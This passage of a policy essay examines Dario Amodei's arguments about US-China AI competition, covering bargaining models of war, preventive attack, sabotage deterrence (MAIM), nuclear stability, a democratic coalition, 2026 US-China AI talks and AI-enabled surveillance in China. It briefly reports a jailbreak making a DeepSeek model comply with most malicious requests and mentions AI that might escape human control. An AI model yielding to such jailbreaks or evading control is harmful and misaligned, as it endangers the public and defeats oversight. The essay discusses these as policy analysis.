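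This result depends on the assumptions that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always get a peaceful settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), objected that a country can't impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their model, one country makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. The first country may knowingly offer too little to satisfy a strong opponent, hoping that the opponent is weak.

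Suppose, with invented figures, that countries A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting over it. A thinks there is a 65% chance that B's AI is strong, which would give B a 75% chance of winning a war. If B's AI is weak, B's chance of winning is 25%. B will therefore accept 0.65 or more if it is strong, and 0.15 or more if it is weak. If A offers 0.65, it keeps 0.35 for certain. If A offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when B is weak and gets a war worth 0.15 to it when B is strong, for an average of about 0.40. So A makes the low offer even though it thinks B is probably strong, and the two countries fight if B is strong.

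Slantchev and Tarar would call this mutual optimism, since A is hopeful enough to gamble and B is strong enough to refuse. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reject that use of the term. They say bargaining involves mutual optimism only when the two sides' expected gains from war add up to more than the prize. They don't in the example above, where A gives itself a 42.5% chance of winning and a strong B gives itself 75%. These add up to 1.175, just under the limit of 1.2. Both countries would have preferred some peaceful split to war, but A gambled on getting a better split for itself.

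The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it matters for Amodei's argument. One country's uncertainty about the other's strength can be enough to lead to war, even if they don't both expect an easy victory. The cost of war still matters. If it were 0.5 for each side in this example, A would risk the low offer only if it thought the chance of a strong B was below 20%.

### What "offense-dominant" means between two countries

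In the offense-dominant world Amodei fears, two countries could go to war even if neither was mistaken about anything. Suppose both know that whichever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, and that war would do each of them harm equal to 10% of the value of what they're disputing. Each would need at least 70% of what's in dispute to give up the chance to strike first, and they can't both have that much. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each fear being shot in the back.

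Heavy damage from war also helps keep the peace here. If the damage were 0.5 for each side, a share of 0.3 would be enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the two countries could easily agree.

AI might also favor attackers by making wars more decisive, so that they ended in total victory or defeat more often than in stalemate. Fearon argues that this could make war less likely, because governments that care most about survival would be reluctant to gamble. Whether an offense-dominant world is more violent therefore depends on what the attacker gains by going first, since two countries that could each easily destroy everything might be afraid to wait or afraid to start a war.

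Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. He thinks it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. In 1914 Europe's leaders held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. AI could make the advantage more dangerous because the technology changes so quickly that two governments might have only months to get used to a new weapon before the next one arrived.

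### Would it be safer if one side led?

Amodei concludes that democracies should be ahead when powerful AI arrives. A large lead would reduce some of these dangers if both sides recognized it, since a country that knows it would lose has little reason to fight. Suppose instead that the United States put its chance of winning at 95% and China put its own at 30%. If each expected a war to do it damage worth 10% of what was in dispute, the United States would hold out for at least 85% and China for at least 20%, so they couldn't agree on a split.

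The period before the United States establishes a lead in AI could be more dangerous than parity. Suppose China has a 50% chance of winning a war today but expects only a 10% chance once American AI has pulled ahead, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to China, but if it waits, it will have to accept almost nothing. Both countries would prefer a deal that gave China 0.45 forever, but no court could make the United States keep that promise once it was stronger. China could therefore have a reason to attack now, which is called a preventive war.

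China's leaders could reason this way without expecting an American invasion. Fearon points out that a declining country may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they thought Russia was growing stronger every year. Amodei hopes that democracies will have "the stronger hand" when countries negotiate the rules for AI, and a Chinese leader might fight to avoid that kind of future.

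Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that preventive wars and surprise attacks share a cause, which is a large, rapid shift in power that no promise can offset. Amodei warns of such a shift because recursive self-improvement could let the side in the lead pull away and become very hard to catch. The faster and more complete that lead would be, the more reason the other side has to act before it is too late.

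Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two motives for a preventive attack: to deny a rival the advantages of advanced AI and to secure them for oneself. The second motive could tempt the leading country. Amodei writes that export controls can delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips. An American president might then feel pressure to use the lead before it disappeared. Amodei told Patel that he didn't want the leading country to take complete control, but a future president might disagree.

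One reply is that a Chinese attack on American data centers would risk nuclear war. If war lowered each side's payoff by 0.5 in the example above, attacking now would be worth nothing to China, and it would do at least as well by waiting. This is a good reply, but it also supports the case for parity. If nuclear weapons would stop China from attacking while it fell behind, they should also stop two equally strong countries from attacking each other. Anyone arguing for an American lead needs to explain why deterrence would work when China is behind but fail when the two countries are equal.

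A country can also make its rise less threatening. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to weaken the motive for a preventive war. Amodei's willingness to sell China the cures that AI discovers is a limited version of this. It would probably not reassure a government worried about its military position, and he wouldn't share the chips that might reassure it.

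### Sabotage instead of war

A country that feared falling behind could try to sabotage its rival's AI project without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In their view, no country would try to dominate the world with AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers.

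*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND assessment of the proposal, describes it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. One important weakness of the comparison is that nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. China would have to judge from outside whether an American data center was training an ordinary commercial model or the one that would decide the contest. It could start a war over nothing by acting too early, or wait for proof until it was too late to stop the rival.

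Sabotage might also fail, because a company can keep copies of its model in several places and resume training elsewhere. But hacking a data center is much less likely to start a war than bombing one, so it may be useful to a frightened government that would otherwise consider something worse.

Others want to remove the reasons for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, recommends mutual restraint, assurances between the great powers and greater resilience. RAND has published a strategy called "AGI Rideout", which would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive its rival building AGI first has less reason to attack beforehand.

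This is a better response to Amodei's fears about war than a lead alone, because it would help whichever country was ahead. But it would be difficult to carry out. Amodei argues that only a country with comparable AI could defend itself against powerful AI. If he is right, a country that was far behind could not make itself safe by preparing.

### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

The future of nuclear deterrence may matter more than who is ahead in AI, because whether two countries fight depends so much on how much each would lose in a war. Amodei told Patel he didn't know whether nuclear deterrence would remain stable. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he suggests that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches.

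Submarines would be very hard to eliminate. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so navies search mostly by sound. AI can pick out faint patterns in sonar recordings, but the attacker would still have to put enough sensors in the right parts of the ocean, which would take years and be difficult to hide. It would also have to find almost all the submarines at about the same time. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and those chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 35% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one would survive in about one attempt in ten. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

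The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent, since a method that finds one could find the rest. But a leader couldn't fully test the plan in advance, and would be risking the country on it.

Hacking is a more immediate concern. Mythos has already found serious software flaws, and hacking doesn't require a new fleet of sensors. But disabling a country's warning satellites wouldn't disarm it. The United States also has ground-based radars, and submarines can retaliate after an attack has landed. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

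Interference with warning systems could more easily cause a war by accident. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who knew that an enemy AI might be inside the system would have a harder decision, because he couldn't trust either a warning or the lack of one. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents sensibly agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that wouldn't protect those humans from false information.

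Amodei also doubts that nuclear threats would work against every kind of attack. An invader with a vast swarm of drones might bet that its victim wouldn't start a nuclear war in response. A government that gained control of another country gradually, through propaganda and surveillance, might never do anything that clearly called for a nuclear response. These attacks are more plausible than the sudden destruction of every submarine, because the attacker only has to avoid provoking a nuclear response.

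Amodei wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, but admits that no one knows which defenses would work. China may have more reason to worry, because it has about 600 warheads to America's roughly 3,700, and only six missile submarines, which are thought to be noisier than American ones. If the United States gets powerful AI first, China's deterrent will probably be in doubt before America's is. China could respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. If the United States wanted a stable lead, it would therefore have to leave China confident that it could still retaliate.

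### Does the argument count against everyone?

Patel thought Amodei had given "a fully general argument against the diffusion of AI technology". If two countries with powerful AI might misjudge each other, so might any other two, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from one pair with two countries to ten with five. By this reasoning, Amodei should also worry about powerful AI in India or France.

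The bargaining model suggests that Amodei could have resisted this more than he did. The danger depends on what the two countries are fighting over, because the damage from a war matters more when the prize is small. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, but nobody expects them to use them on each other, because they have no dispute worth a war. China and the United States have a serious dispute over Taiwan. Amodei's argument applies most strongly to rivals like these and hardly at all to friendly countries.

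A general argument against spreading a technology can also be right. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, partly because governments worked hard to stop the spread. AI is harder to restrict because it has so many peaceful uses. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection to which Fearon contributed, considers whether advanced AI will mainly put destructive power in more hands rather than change the nuclear balance. If it does, a policy aimed only at China would miss much of the danger.

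Amodei largely accepted Patel's point. He said "we will get diffusion eventually", and that what matters is the situation when it begins. His argument about war is therefore a case for delaying diffusion. The United States could use the extra years to protect its computer systems, secure its nuclear forces and negotiate limits with China. If it used them only to build stronger AI, the two countries could face the same risk of war a few years later, with more powerful weapons.

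## What would democracies do with a lead in AI?

Amodei told Patel that he wants democracies to lead in AI so that they can get better terms when countries negotiate over the technology. This works only if democracies turn their lead into real power before it disappears, and their governments use that power to bargain.

### Critical moments and the "rules of the road"

Amodei expects models to keep getting smarter even after powerful AI arrives, but he thinks that at certain points AI will suddenly give a country a large security advantage. In his main example, a country's AI can break into any computer system without an equally good defense. Countries would reach these points at different times. He doesn't know whether to expect one "critical moment", a few, or a longer "critical window".

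After that, he said, people would understand that the world had changed, and governments would negotiate the "rules of the road", openly or not. He wants democracies to have more leverage in those talks, but not to simply announce that they are in charge. The other side would always be catching up, he said, and taking complete control would be wrong anyway. He would rather see a coalition of democracies in the lead than the United States alone, though he admitted that this takes more cooperation than governments currently seem to want.

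Amodei didn't say what the rules would cover. It's also hard to see how the advantage in his example would give a government only a stronger negotiating position. A government that could read all of its rival's files would know exactly how little the rival would settle for, and could probably shut down much of the rival's economy. Whether it negotiated or gave orders would then depend mostly on its own restraint.

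### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic set out its hopes and fears in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China published on 14 May. The paper describes two possible situations in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the world.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company releases a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer systems and set the norms for AI. More countries want to join them because they have the best technology, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI and trade.

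In the second scenario, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster in its economy and army. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap AI services in many poorer countries, and Chinese hackers have gained more access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Democracies developed the technology first but have no security advantage from it.

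The paper leaves out the possibility that the United States might gain a two-year lead and use it badly, or that China might react violently to falling behind. Anthropic calls the first scenario a lead for democracies, but every leading AI company in it is American, and Japan and France would be customers. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A decision like that also affects users in allied countries, whose governments have no say in it.

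### A coalition with conditions

In June, Amodei proposed a coalition that would give other democracies a larger role. It resembles the "entente" he suggested in 2024, but he gave more detail about what members would get and have to do.

Member democracies would freely share chips and chip-making machines with one another and together deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies could meet compatible standards everywhere, and drug approvals so that new medicines spread faster. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and shared intelligence. If AI caused mass unemployment in one country, the others would help contain the economic damage.

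In return for the benefits of membership, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties. Democracies would join first, followed by less obvious candidates willing to meet these standards. Members would keep authority over their own affairs. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, and expects the benefits to attract governments that would not join out of principle.

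The European Union shows that this can work. Eight formerly communist countries joined it in 2004, after years of rewriting their laws to qualify. But the government of Hungary, one of the eight, later weakened the courts and the independent press. The EU could withhold money from Hungary but had no way to expel it. Amodei doesn't explain who would judge whether a member still met the coalition's standards, or what would happen if it didn't. An expelled member would presumably keep the chips it already had.

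Democracies would also face pressure to relax the standards from the start, because some autocracies have the money and energy that AI companies need. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a huge data-center complex in the United Arab Emirates, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic.

Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei's plan relies on a closed group to handle dangers that cross its borders. An engineered virus or an AI that escaped control would harm members and non-members alike. This is a fair criticism of the coalition as a safety plan. China would probably stay out, because it could not meet the entry conditions without giving up much of its surveillance and censorship. Yet it is the country whose cooperation on safety the United States needs most. Amodei would have to deal with Beijing separately, as he proposed in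 September.

### How quickly does a lead become power?

Patel doubted that a decisive moment would come. He said he had kept asking in their 2023 interview about a key turning point two or three years away. Those years had passed, and AI had simply improved and spread. He expected everybody to keep getting more AI and thought nobody could predict who would gain most.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy, and that being first to invent it matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook every other country by training large numbers of engineers and using machine tools across its industries.

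Electricity took decades to have its full effect. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half around 1920. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a single steam engine that drove everything through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and redesign the building. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar delay in armies, where electricity eventually changed almost everything but did so slowly. (Dafoe is one of the people Amodei thanks for commenting on his June essay.)

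The value of a lead depends on how long it is compared with this delay. The table shows the largest gap that would open between two countries, as a share of AI's full effect, if both put AI to use at the same steady rate but one started 18 months earlier.

| Time needed to put AI fully to use | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 40 years (roughly electricity's pace in American factories) | 4% |
| 10 years | 15% |
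| 3 years | 50% |
| 18 months or less | 100% |

If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, the country behind would hardly notice the other's lead. If full adoption took 18 months, the leader would finish before its rival began, and there would be a critical moment like the one Amodei describes. The country behind might also adopt AI faster. If the leader needed ten years and its rival seven, the rival would catch up five years after the leader started, and then move ahead. Anthropic's second scenario is a version of this. Ding is less worried about China overtaking in this way, because he thinks it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

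Amodei believes that adoption will be quick. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military ability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, in "weeks, not years".

This is hard to reconcile with what Amodei told Patel about businesses, which need months to get even an easy product through legal and security checks. Armies have at least as many checks, and they also need equipment. In his June example, Amodei assigns 10 million of the 100 million geniuses to making drones, but they would still need factories, and China makes most of the world's commercial drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. He agrees that the United States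 can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, not demonstrated, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

Amodei's best answer is that AI, unlike electricity, can install itself, by rewriting the old software that blocks its adoption and explaining itself to the people who have to use it. Patel made much the same point earlier in the interview, when he called slow adoption an excuse for what the models couldn't do. He said an AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes, so it should be easier to bring in than a new employee. If Patel was right, he had less reason to doubt that a decisive moment could come.

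AI can also help to build better AI, which widens the gap between a leader and its followers. If AI doubles the speed of research, and American companies reach that stage six months before Chinese ones, they will make what used to be a year's progress before the Chinese companies speed up too. The Chinese companies will still be six months behind in time, but the gap in ability will have doubled. Amodei said in September that this kind of acceleration had begun around the summer.

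The events of 2026 support Amodei most strongly on hacking, where AI can have an effect without new factories or trained soldiers. After getting access to the AI model Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

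Mythos is the closest thing so far to one of Amodei's critical moments, and its developer used the lead for defense by giving selected partners a chance to repair their software. But a company made that choice, before any democracy had decided how to use such a lead. We also can't learn much from the episode about how fast AI will change armies or factories, and Ding's evidence is still more useful on that question.

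### Does the stronger side get the rules it wants?

Even if a lead in AI gives democracies power, it may not produce the agreement Amodei wants. The United States had a more complete lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere, with inspections and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and saw the plan as a way to stop it from ever building a bomb. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

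The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The nuclear powers had more success getting weaker countries to accept limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world promised never to build nuclear weapons, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague commitment from the nuclear powers to disarm.

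Negotiating from a lead therefore seems to work well with countries that don't expect to catch up, and badly with a determined rival that does. China looks more like the Soviet Union in 1946, since Amodei himself expects it to make its own advanced chips eventually. The comparison isn't exact, because the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and didn't intend to use them to force an agreement, while a lead in AI might bring economic benefits that China would want to share. But the comparison is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that productive engagement with China is most likely when the United States has a large advantage.

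### Can a lead buy time?

Amodei also wants democracies to have a lead so that they have time to build AI more carefully. In September, he wrote that slowing down might give safety research an extra year or two.

If China doesn't slow down, the United States can gain only as much extra time as it has lead. With a six-month lead, if American companies stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in a year, during which they do six months' worth of work. Either way, they gain six months and lose the lead. To gain one or two years, they would need a lead that long, which is what Anthropic hopes for by 2028. In May it estimated the lead at "at least several months". Using up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, the situation Amodei most wants to avoid.

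The calculation is slightly too pessimistic if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Even so, Amodei's claim that companies could slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI" is true only if something else also slows China. He has proposed stricter chip controls and an agreement with Beijing, either of which might do so.

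The agreement is the third step of Amodei's September plan, in which he warns that compliance would be hard to verify. He won't accept a slowdown that lets China build AI first. In November, he repeated that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first, and said the United States should pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

Verification would be difficult but not hopeless. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors worked outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, for 13 years. Large data centers are about as hard to hide as missile factories, because they use so much electricity. But an inspector at the gate can't tell whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or running AI research, since the same chips can do both.

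Verifying a promise to slow down would require someone to inspect the work itself, and Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key to doing so. But China would have to let evaluators into DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the United States would have to let evaluators China trusted into OpenAI and Anthropic, where they might learn methods the United States wants to protect. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Doing this before agreeing to limits seems right, since neither government could rely on a limit it had no way to check.

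China's AI companies also have weaker safety practices. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies have shown some signs of interest in safety, and 17 of them signed voluntary commitments in December 2024.

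China would have one strong reason to accept a slowdown, because the country that is behind has the most to fear from a leader whose AI is improving itself. But a deal that slowed both countries equally would still keep China behind, and Amodei isn't offering chips in exchange, so he would have to persuade Beijing that it would fall even further behind without the deal.

### Beijing's reply

The first response was hostile. Amodei's September essay also asked the American government to stop selling China powerful chips, crack down on smuggling and close off remote access to data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry treated this as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports. (The phrase "Cold War script" comes from the headline.)

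The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted three researchers who criticized the plan. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

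These critics had an obvious interest in attacking the plan, but Xiang described it accurately. Amodei would say the two parts belong together, because Beijing will take a slowdown seriously only if it can't win the race. That may be true, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would use any extra time to get further ahead.

Some American writers share the complaint. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and notes that he had just told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard finds a deeper problem in the same essay. He asks why, if AI may soon escape human control, we should assume that the United States would control the AI that gave it such an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's answer is the slowdown, so the value of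 a lead depends on whether the leader actually slows down.

### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner had reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, had expected the two governments to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

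Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese government writes "AI" and the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two weeks after its commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Amodei praised the incident channel in his November essay.

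In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two governments made no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

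During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow, and the two countries set up a direct line the following year. But a direct line doesn't help if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

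Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the November 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though "involved" could mean as little as a person approving whatever the machine suggests. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained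 unsettled.

So far the talks have produced modest promises that apply equally to both sides, and it isn't clear that the American lead won the United States better terms. Trump doesn't seem to want to use the lead that way. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Amodei hopes a lead will make the United States feel safe enough to slow down, but a larger lead might not change Trump's mind, because he was worried that the United States would lose its lead if it were more cautious.

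## Does AI make authoritarian governments harder to remove?

A democratic lead in AI would do little by itself to help people already living under a dictatorship. Amodei told Patel that if powerful AI divided the world in two, one part could be authoritarian "in a way that's very difficult to displace".

### Why dictators have needed other people

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argues that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that most people will refuse an order that is cruel enough. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. Refusal doesn't always work. In the spring of 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army court-martialed him and sent other units.

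Armed drones would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse, and Amodei imagines swarms of them following every citizen. AI could also read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. An AI companion that knew someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions. AI could also advise the ruler on strategy, as what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

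Surveillance shows most clearly how much labor AI could save. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people and still couldn't read everything. If each person in a country of 100 million writes and speaks 15,000 words a day, and a human reader needs about an hour to read them, the government would need 12.5 million full-time readers. If AI could read a million tokens for ten cents, the same work would cost about $200,000 a day. That price is an assumption, and recording everyone's speech would cost far more than analyzing it, but the government would need very few people to carry out the surveillance.

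Dictators face coups as well as protests. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI could help a ruler catch plotters, but the few people who ran the system would be more dangerous to him than any general. If they overthrew him, they would inherit the same tools. AI might therefore do more to preserve a dictatorship than to keep a particular dictator in power.

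### What Amodei wrote about autocracy

Patel quoted a line from Amodei's January essay, that autocracy "is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He took this to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist, and that the leading country should decide what governments other countries may have. Amodei replied that he had been exploring a stronger view than his own and "wasn't necessarily endorsing" it.

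The text mostly supports Amodei. Patel left out the start of the sentence, "It is possible to have an even stronger version of this position". Amodei did endorse the view that the world should develop a taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism and treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

His account in the interview still differs from the essay. He told Patel that the stronger view was "interventionist" and might mean getting rid of authoritarian governments from the beginning. The passage in the essay suggests that democracy may turn out to be the only workable form of government "if humanity is to have a good future", and doesn't mention overthrowing anyone. Amodei raised no objection to the stronger view in the essay. In the interview, he said that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government might be impossible and could provoke those governments into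 dangerous actions now, though he didn't rule it out.

Patel could have found better support for his concern a few paragraphs earlier, where Amodei says he himself wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Chinese government would probably see little difference between that and an attempt to overthrow it. Other governments might worry too, since the V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024.

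### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people. It compares 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mostly local, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

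Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases worked. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest on a given day. Where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, favorable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

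A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is close to the change Amodei fears. The contracts also helped the companies that sold the AI. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to begin exporting. Government spending on repression was therefore helping to fund better AI, which could then make repression easier.

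However, the estimated effect on unrest is imprecise, and two of the four main versions pass only a fairly lenient statistical test. The study also measures protests, which are very different from the fall of a government. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has used surveillance against the Uyghurs most intensively, the regional government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year around 2017. The surveillance technology of that period worked alongside a huge police force and did not replace it.

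Surveillance also failed to prevent protests against covid restrictions in many Chinese cities in November 2022. Police used phone data and cameras to find some participants afterwards, but the government dropped most restrictions within weeks.

Newer AI can analyze what people write as well as their faces. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag sensitive Chinese posts. One example used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which suggests that a ruler's followers will desert him. A filter for banned words would probably miss it. A month earlier, OpenAI had closed accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor Western social media for calls to protest in support of human rights in China. The users claimed to be sending their findings to Chinese security services.

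In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research group partly funded by the Australian government, described the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. It also found work on language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which could help the authorities monitor people whose languages Chinese-language systems handle poorly. These reports are good evidence of what Chinese officials and companies want AI to do, but much weaker evidence of whether it reduces dissent, which Beraja and colleagues could measure for facial recognition.

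### Selling surveillance to other governments

China's surveillance technology can also help governments elsewhere. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies made 215.

Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones. China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, didn't show the same skew toward less democratic buyers. Less democratic countries also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time.

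This pattern supports Amodei's concern that China could help other authoritarian governments stay in power without conquering anyone, but it doesn't prove that the technology damaged the elections. Fear may lead a government both to buy cameras and to harass the opposition. The researchers also relied largely on publicly known deals and couldn't see how buyers used the equipment.

### Could dictatorship become obsolete?

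Amodei hopes that if authoritarian rule becomes more frightening, people will work harder to stop it and value their own rights more. He told Patel that industrialization made feudalism unworkable, and that AI might similarly make dictatorships "morally obsolete".

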